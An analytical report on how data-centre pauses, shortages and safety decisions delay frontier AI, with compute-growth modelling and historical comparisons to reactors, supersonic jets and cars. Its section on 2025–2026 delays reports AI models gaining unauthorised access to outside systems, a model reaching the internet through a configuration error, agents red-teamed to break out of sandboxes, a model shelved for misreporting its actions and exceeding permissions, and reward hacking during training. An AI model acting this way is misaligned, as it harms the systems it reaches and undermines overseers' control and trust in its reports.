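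The US has since relaxed that ban. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is a generation older than the chips in Colossus 2, and Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying it, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, although some outside estimates were higher. Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of about 1.1 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

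A permit freeze in Texas or New Mexico could help Chinese companies get more computing power, but only indirectly. If American sites lacked the electricity to run some of Nvidia's chips, Nvidia might sell those chips to data centres in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies already rent capacity. US export rules could limit this, but they would have to cover rented computing as well as shipments to China.

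Slower American progress would still narrow the gap with China. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If American developers lost three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the gap would fall to about four months. But Chinese developers might slow too, because they learn partly from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

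## How much later would AI capabilities arrive if computing grew more slowly?

If all the American data centres that state pauses could delay in 2028 opened a year late, the most capable AI models would probably arrive three or four months later. The local bans in force in October 2026 would delay them by about ten days. Both estimates assume that progress depends on computing power alone. If algorithms would keep improving without more computing power, the delays would be roughly half as long.

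### From computing power to longer tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a model that links growth in compute to growth in AI capability. They measure capability by an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. METR, the research nonprofit that devised the measure, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

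The first equation relates the horizon, Y, to training:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train the model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that doubles A gets the same result from half the compute. F is whatever function turns the product of A and C into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the algorithms get better. The equation omits the number of researchers because the model assumes that chips for experiments limit progress, not people to design them.

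Under this equation, a developer that stopped adding experimental compute would still improve its algorithms, but more and more slowly. Steady progress requires steady growth in E, and the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Now suppose that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by k%, with the algorithms unchanged. If the developer also divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the equations combine into one:

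growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

OpenAI's research compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that k was also constant and expect it to stay constant. If it does, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

They estimate k at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon grows nearly as fast as research compute, which fits OpenAI's record.

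### How well the model fits

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether k is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. If k is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

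The lines were close to that. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. The largest models' horizons fell slightly below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the large ones. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 94.9%.

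Two families are a small sample, and the researchers mostly inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The bigger limitation is that the test covers only the first equation. It holds the algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute. Past trends can't show this either, because OpenAI's staff and budget grew along with its chips.

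Newer measurements fit the model poorly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier seven months. But OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI notes is roughly in line with the longer trend in frontier training runs. Capability therefore seems to have accelerated without a matching acceleration in compute. Perhaps new training methods explain this, in which case a shortage of compute may delay capabilities less than the model predicts.

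### A lasting slowdown at OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The researchers assumed that the slower growth would continue after 2030.

On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after growth has slowed.

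If each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before, as the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest, the delay for week-long tasks in the model rises from two years to seven. Including the number of researchers as an input makes much less difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The projected dates already look too late, given how quickly horizons have grown since 2024. The projected delays may also be too long, because models would pass more of the milestones before the slowdown began. These delays are for a permanent slowdown caused by OpenAI's budget, and a data-centre pause of a year or two is a much smaller interruption.

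### Turning a slow year into months

The same model gives a simple rule for temporary slowdowns. Let g be the normal growth rate of compute, expressed as the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor, so that compute that quadruples each year has a g of ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose growth falls to g' for T years. The logarithm of compute then rises by g'T, which would have taken only g'T/g years at the normal rate. The developer has fallen behind by the difference:

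lag = T − g'T/g = T(1 − g'/g)

Capability falls behind by the same amount of time as compute, because its growth in the model is proportional to compute growth. The constants k, λ and β cancel out, so we don't need their values to calculate the lag. If g halves for a year, the lag is six months. When growth returns to normal, the lag stops increasing but doesn't disappear.

The rule treats algorithms as responding to a shortage at once. In practice they would take months, and training a model takes time too, so part of the delay would appear after the shortage ended.

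OpenAI's computing power may grow more slowly than before even without new rules. The company expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with about threefold before. Accounting for better chips, growth in its computing power would fall from about 4.1-fold to 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI would then fall 1.7 months further behind its old pace each year, putting it more than three months behind by the end of 2027.

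### What late data centres would cost

The following example illustrates this rule and is not a forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. Suppose the United States has 100 gigawatts of data centres, another 62.2 are due within a year, and computing power per watt improves 1.4-fold. If everything opens on time, total computing power rises 2.27-fold (1.622 × 1.4). If 30 gigawatts open a year late, it rises only 1.85-fold (1.322 × 1.4). The natural logarithm of 1.85 (0.62) is about three-quarters of that of 2.27 (0.82), so the lag is about a quarter of a year, or three months. If only 5.7 gigawatts are late, the lag is about two weeks.

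The 62.2 gigawatts are SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028. Before the November elections, it calculated that state pauses could affect between 5.7 and 30 gigawatts.

The other two numbers were assumptions, but published figures can replace them. S&P Global puts the power demand of American data centres at 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, up 28% in a year. Adding the 38 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware reports for 2027 gives about 120 gigawatts at the start of 2028.

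OpenAI's record is a reasonable guide to efficiency gains. Its computing power grew 17-fold in two years while its electricity use grew 9.5-fold, so computing power per watt grew about 1.34-fold a year. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI estimated the computing power by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold.

Most of these data centres also run websites, shops and office software. Business Today (2026) reports a Stanford estimate that AI data centres drew only 29.6 gigawatts worldwide in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* similarly puts the chips alone at more than 10 gigawatts.

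Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 50 gigawatts of new data centres worldwide in 2027, about as much as the world had built by 2024. If all of that is for AI, and another 20 gigawatts opened in 2026, AI data centres would total about 100 gigawatts by 2028. The last row of the table uses this total and the assumption that the United States keeps its present share of new construction.

| Data centres counted | Installed before 2028 | Due in 2028 | Yearly gain per watt | Lag if 30 GW are late | Lag if 5.7 GW are late |
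|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed figures | 100 GW | 62.2 GW | 1.4-fold | 3.0 months | 16 days |
| All in the United States | 120 GW | 62.2 GW | 1.34-fold | 3.0 months | 16 days |
| AI only, worldwide | 100 GW | 82 GW | 1.34-fold | 2.4 months | 13 days |

The delay is about the same whichever fleet one counts. But the table assumes that the average chip improves on schedule even when new data centres are finished late, which would require owners to put new chips into old data centres.

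A frontier developer that had to wait for new buildings would lose somewhat more time. If it planned to quadruple its compute in 2028 but lost 48% of its new capacity, the same share as the country, its compute would grow 2.55-fold instead and it would fall 3.9 months behind. In the milder case, it would lose 9% of its new capacity and fall 19 days behind.

Smaller delays have proportionally smaller effects. Even if all 2.3 gigawatts held up by local bans failed to come online in 2027, the lag would be about ten days. In Rystad Energy's longer scenario for a new Texas pause, the country is 4% short of capacity at the end of 2029. At the growth in computing power expected that year, closing that gap would take about a month.

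A nationwide halt, such as the moratorium on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, would be far more serious. One opponent, who shares his fear of a catastrophe, guessed that even a year's freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only "a matter of months", since existing data centres would keep running and developers would put their money into better research. The rule implies a similar delay of seven months if no American data centre opened in 2028 but chips in the existing ones improved at the usual rate.

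### Would the delay last?

Rystad Energy assumes that builders eventually complete every delayed data centre project. If they complete the late projects as well as those already due the following year, compute grows faster than normal for a while and the lag shrinks. A permanent lag requires each later year's projects to slip too. That could happen if builders had too few electricians or turbines to work on both sets of projects at once, or if officials worked slowly through the backlog. Rystad's estimate of 3 gigawatts delayed in Texas assumes that agencies issue approvals about two months after a new pause ends. If approvals took six to eight months, the estimate would rise to about 7 gigawatts.

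Some people who want a slowdown worry that capabilities could jump after a halt if researchers improved their algorithms during it and a large number of chips then arrived at once.

Developers can also protect research by giving customers less compute. Serving customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If the developer that planned to quadruple its compute lost 9% of the new capacity, it could keep its research on schedule by giving customers 14% less compute than planned. If it lost 48%, keeping research on schedule would leave customers with barely more compute than they had at the start of the year, and the company would give up most of its expected growth in sales. A rich developer can therefore prevent a small shortage from slowing its research, but probably not a large one.

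OpenAI and Anthropic can also outbid smaller users of compute for a few years. Their buying probably contributed to the rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute, the top of its estimate for the end of 2025, and grow a third faster than the industry. They would then have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. A shortage in 2028 might therefore affect mostly other users, but one in the early 2030s would mainly affect the leading developers.

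### Can better algorithms replace missing chips?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, attribute the past decade's AI progress to three trends. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, allowing the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year. Better algorithms have provided a further gain of roughly threefold a year, so effective compute has grown more than tenfold annually.

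Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests and finds gains of four- to eightfold a year, depending on the method and on which Llama family is the reference. Some of its margins of error run from no progress to tenfold gains. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold gain, with a range from about twofold to 37-fold.

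If algorithms improved threefold a year however few chips researchers had, contrary to their model, compute would account for only 56% of the growth in effective compute, and the frontier developer's lag would shrink from 3.9 months to 2.2. With sixfold gains, the lag would be 1.7 months. The disagreement over compute and algorithms therefore changes the estimated lag by about half. Even on the view most favourable to algorithms, losing nearly half of a year's new capacity would still delay the developer by weeks.

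Algorithmic progress probably depends partly on growth in computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of past algorithmic gains to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer that today's language models use, and they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save more computing in larger models, so a developer that stops scaling up loses part of the benefit. The paper concludes that further gains may need "ever-increasing compute", and that past gains helped the biggest developers most.

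Experiments may also have to get larger. If an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, researchers have to test it near the size of the models they intend to sell, which grow every year. Slower growth in compute would then delay both new algorithms and training runs, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

### When AI does the research

Their model deliberately excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over research and improve algorithms at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. The model assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so a million AI researchers would make no faster progress than a thousand human ones with the same chips.

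Whether that is realistic depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, expresses this as the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make progress with few experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress. The paper's data on leading AI companies pointed to substitutes in one version of the analysis and to complements in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

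AI systems that do research also need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats compute as both the source of AI labour and a tool for experiments. In its model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A developer short of data centres would have fewer AI researchers at first, but each improvement they made would let its chips do more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other possible bottlenecks in AI-led research, including a lack of good data and tasks that still need a person.

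If AI-led research accelerated on existing chips, later data-centre pauses would slow it much less. Earlier pauses could still delay that acceleration, because developers need compute to train a model good enough to do the research.

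## What did delay frontier models in 2025 and 2026?

The leading developers postponed or canceled frontier models in 2025 and 2026, mostly because of security incidents or disappointing test results. A US national-security order also took one model offline for 19 days. Rules against present harms delayed some releases in Europe, but no developer is known to have delayed the training of a frontier model, or its first release anywhere, because of such a rule.

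### OpenAI's two training pauses

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. After its July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and monitor more of what its models did. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

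OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold had begun by 18 August, so it lasted at least ten days, and less than two months if it began after the July incident. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed the release of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might be able to find and exploit security flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI had not published an earlier date, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of those four weeks was delay. OpenAI did have the chips to train Astra, which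 came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It was broader than the first because OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training restarted on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

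The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. By the previous section's estimate, the local data-centre bans in force in October would delay AI capabilities by about ten days. OpenAI's decisions about its own safety therefore seem to have interrupted its work for longer than all those bans are likely to delay AI capabilities. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI could presumably use some of the idle chips for other work during the first pause, and its competitors kept training.

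OpenAI's new monitoring could add to the delay. The company estimates that monitoring takes extra computing equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors (running a model to get its output). If OpenAI monitored everything its chips did, it would get a sixth less work from them. Assuming its computing power quadruples each year, it would make up that loss in nearly seven weeks. If it monitored half, it would take less than four weeks. In either case, the delay would not grow over time.

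Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should pause until they reach a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that market pressure would help determine how long a pause lasts. A voluntary pause is vulnerable to that pressure because the company that starts it can also end it. Anthropic had already dropped a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

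### Models that were not good enough

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In tests, the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did, and it sometimes went beyond the task it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

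OpenAI plans to give the shelved model more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company therefore keeps the most expensive part of its work, and the next release may be delayed by much less than a full training cycle.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but Google missed that date while trying to improve the model's coding, according to Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues*. Current and former employees also blamed layers of management and several overlapping coding projects, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. The model was still in testing in late July, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini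 models* (2026) reported, and had not been released as of 3 September. United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved it.

Scarce computing may have made this delay worse. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) explains that changing a large Pro model takes more computing than changing one of Google's smaller Flash models, so several teams can try out ideas on Flash at once. Customer demand was also rising fast. The text that Google's models processed for outside developers grew from 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, and the company said its computing supply remained constrained. Of the missed releases so far, this is the one that a data-centre limit is most likely to have contributed to, but there is no public evidence that such a limit contributed to any of them.

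In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, then its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its newer Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

### What slowed Anthropic

After its own security incidents, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments were still paused pending human review or better monitoring software.

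Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests the model had finished training well before the pause. If so, any delay would affect a later model, and outsiders might never notice it.

Anthropic had slowed parts of its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from pre-training or reinforcement learning to safeguards. Anthropic gives cheating models and the risk of attack as the reasons, and does not mention a lawsuit or a regulator.

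A government order interrupted the sale of Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

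The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The order was a national-security measure, not a rule against present harms, but it shows how quickly a government can act against a frontier company when it has a suitable power. The order took effect within hours, while the *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since 2023. But the order only withdrew a finished model and did not require Anthropic to stop training the next one.

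### Florida's request for a halt

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. The underlying suit uses laws written for everyday harms. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists its legal grounds as unfair trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance.

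Uthmeier used the companies' own warnings against them in his motion. AI executives had said that only governments could make the whole industry slow down, and he argues that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

The motion probably did not delay OpenAI. The company had been in its September pause for about a week when Uthmeier filed, and it resumed training three days later without waiting for the court. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning a ruling. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, like the order Arkansas wants.

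### Shortages of equipment and workers

Shortages of chips, power equipment and workers seldom delay a particular model. They usually make data centres open late, so developers' computing power grows more slowly. One exception came in February 2025, when Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that train and run its models. The company gave GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first, and others waited about a week.

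The waits for equipment are much longer. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, nearly two and a half years, and some large gas turbines can take twice as long. AI chips also need a lot of memory, and the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory chips to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. Builders are also short of workers. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that American construction would need 349,000 additional workers in 2026, though most would not work on data centres.

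Rystad Energy expects roughly a third of the American capacity due in 2028 to open late. If slow construction delayed that third by a year, the rule in the previous section would give a delay of about two months, somewhat less than the three or four months for the widest state pauses. But slow construction is already happening, while most of the pauses have only been promised.

### The delays by cause

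| Event | Length | Main cause | Part played by a present-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 rollout, OpenAI, 2025 | About a week for most subscribers | Chip shortage | None known |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta, 2025 | Open-ended | Weak performance | None known |
| Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic, June 2026 | 19 days | National-security order | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google, from June 2026 | At least two months, then shelved | Weak coding, internal organisation, perhaps scarce computing | None known |
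| Reinforcement-learning pause, OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Security incident | None known |
| Largest planned run, OpenAI, to 28 August 2026 | At least ten days | Security incident | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra release, OpenAI, August 2026 | Up to four weeks after the announcement | Dangerous cyber capabilities | None known |
| Higher-risk training environments, Anthropic, August 2026 | Several weeks | Security incidents | None known |
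| Muse model, Meta, 2026 | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | None known |
| Training pause, OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Security incident | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, planned for October 2026 | Open-ended | Misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions | None known |

Some of these events overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total. The list also mixes interrupted training with late releases. Only the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic clearly stopped some training.

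### Delays that leave no record

Companies choose which reasons for a delay to publish. A developer that pauses for safety may look responsible, while one with a weak model can lose customers and investors. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3% after reports of Gemini's delay. A company might therefore cite safety for a delay that also had a commercial cause, but it has less reason to hide a delay caused by regulation.

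Legal risk could still have influenced some decisions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while dozens of injury suits were pending, and announced the decision on the same day as Florida's motion. OpenAI's own tests had found that the model misreported its actions, so releasing it would have given future plaintiffs useful evidence. OpenAI's lawyers may have pointed this out, and Jain's explanation would be true either way. Lawyers can also persuade a company not to use a dataset or start a project, without causing a missed release date. Internal documents sometimes come out in court, but usually years later.

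The list also ends too early to show whether the newest building limits delay frontier models. Project Jupiter was not due to open until 2027, so its blocked pipeline could not have delayed a model that OpenAI trained in 2026. Texas's eight-week permit freeze mostly affected buildings that would open even later. If those limits do delay a frontier model, they will probably first do so in 2027 or 2028.

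## When have rules against everyday harms halted an earlier technology?

The building limits of 2026 are too recent to have stopped a frontier model, but other technologies have faced rules against everyday harms for half a century. In the early 1970s, American officials held up licences for nuclear reactors over the warm water they would discharge, banned supersonic airliners over land because of their noise, and ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90%. Reactor construction later almost stopped and supersonic airliners disappeared, while cars kept selling. The reactor and airliner rules were each only one cause of these failures, and probably not the main one.

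### Nuclear reactors and warm water

A nuclear plant warms the river or bay that cools it, which can harm fish. Until 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that licensed American reactors, considered radiation but gave such effects little attention. That July, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay, a federal appeals court held that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the AEC to weigh environmental effects besides radiation before licensing a plant.

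Nobody could build or run a reactor without an AEC licence, so the ruling affected most planned plants at once. It reopened applications for 97 reactors totalling 87 gigawatts, according to a contemporary account in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The AEC then stopped licensing for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*.

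Much of the building work continued in the meantime. About a third of the 97 reactors were already under construction, and the AEC suspended only parts of a few projects. It let work continue at Calvert Cliffs because stopping would have been very expensive. In April 1972 the same court refused to halt construction of another plant during its review because doing so would be premature, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972). Many plants therefore probably lost less than eighteen months. Calvert Cliffs began producing power in 1975.

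Officials also had a reason to hurry. The chairman of the Federal Power Commission warned that the country was counting on unfinished reactors for 16% of its spare generating capacity in the summer of 1972.

Rising costs did more lasting damage. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not reduce costs, and in three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

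For one Westinghouse reactor design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government report attributed the increase to new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, repeated rework and low morale. Even the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, accepts that these causes are hard to separate. For example, a new rule could force a company to rebuild part of a half-finished plant, and a badly run site would make the rebuilding slower and more expensive.

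Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated what drove up the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspections and other safety work that interfered with construction, and roughly another 30% to research and redesign. That leaves about 40% for falling productivity that no rule directly required. For example, surveyed workers blamed missing materials and tools for about a quarter of their unproductive time. Some of the redesign was also for safety, so regulation's share could be above 30%. But the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a plant's total, and the shares may be different for the rest.

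Most of these safety rules were meant to prevent a radiation accident rather than a present harm, and regulators tightened them after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Workers at nuclear plants installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. The warm water that plants discharged is closer to the harms that data-centre rules address, and a utility could deal with it by paying for cooling towers.

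Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities cancelled many of the reactors they had ordered. They could still serve their customers by burning coal instead. Existing reactors kept running, and nuclear power still provided about a fifth of American electricity in 2019. China, Japan and South Korea continued to build reactors, and did so faster than most countries.

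### Supersonic airliners and noise

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a cone of shock waves, which people hear as a boom when it passes over them. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of these booms by exposing Oklahoma City to eight a day for six months. Residents filed more than 5,000 damage claims, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the trial.

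The FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom at the time, according to FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The ban took away a market from Concorde, the British-French airliner, which could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound but could not fly that fast from New York to Los Angeles. Its makers could not pay to avoid the ban, and building the aircraft abroad did not exempt it because the rule applied to where it flew.

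By then Congress had already ended the American project. It cut off funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after about $1 billion of spending, according to New Atlas' *FAA updates regulations for new supersonic age*. Noise was part of the reason. The physicist William Shurcliff had started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with a few friends in 1967. Economists also doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself, and scientists warned that its exhaust could damage the ozone layer. Shurcliff's campaign could succeed without a ban because the project depended on public money.

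Concorde's record over the Atlantic, where it could fly at full speed, suggests that it would have struggled even without the ban. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it. The two governments subsidised it heavily, yet a round trip still cost $7,000, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban, though they may have expected it. Oil prices roughly quadrupled the following winter, which especially hurt an aircraft that burned so much fuel per passenger.

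New Atlas argues that confining Concorde to a few ocean routes kept it from reaching economies of scale, since its makers built only 20. Overland routes would have helped spread the development costs but wouldn't have reduced the fuel bill.

The ban may have done more to discourage later aircraft. It limited speed instead of noise, so a company that designed a quiet supersonic airliner still could not have flown it over American land. President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban in June 2025. A year later the agency proposed to allow any supersonic flight whose boom raises air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with 1.94 for Concorde.

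In February 2025, the start-up Boom Supersonic showed that at the right speed and altitude, and in suitable weather, the atmosphere bends a plane's shock waves back up before they reach the ground. The FAA still has to write rules for take-off and landing noise, which it aims to finish by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

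### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975, and of nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No available technology could do this. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, called the bill "a threat to the entire American economy". The carmakers' trade association told the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down. The Cry Wolf Project includes both warnings in *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of its collection of industry predictions that it considers false alarms.

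The carmakers did win more time. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe several postponements that moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981. Each postponement was fairly short, but together they added five or six years. Congress also relaxed the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

The companies were fitting catalytic converters by 1975. A converter passes exhaust over metals that turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Specialist catalyst makers developed much of the technology, and a later version could meet even the original limits. New cars are now 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

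The law could have kept cars off the market if the companies had failed to comply. But Congress was always unlikely to allow that, because millions of voters needed cars to get to work. Regulators also ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection, such as airbags, for front seats by July 1973, and that deadline slipped even further. In both cases officials postponed the requirement instead of stopping sales.

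### What made the difference

| Technology | What the rule withheld | Leading companies | Could they avoid it abroad? | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | A federal licence | Four American reactor makers, selling to many utilities | Reactor makers could sell abroad, but utilities could not move | Strong in 1971, weaker later |
| Supersonic airliners | Overland routes in the US | One project each in the US, western Europe and the Soviet Union | No, because the ban covered foreign aircraft | Weak at the price |
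| Cars | Nothing for long, since money bought a solution | Three companies sold most American cars | No, because the limits covered imports | Very strong |
| Frontier AI | Some sites, permits and data | About five | Partly, but slowly | Strong and growing |

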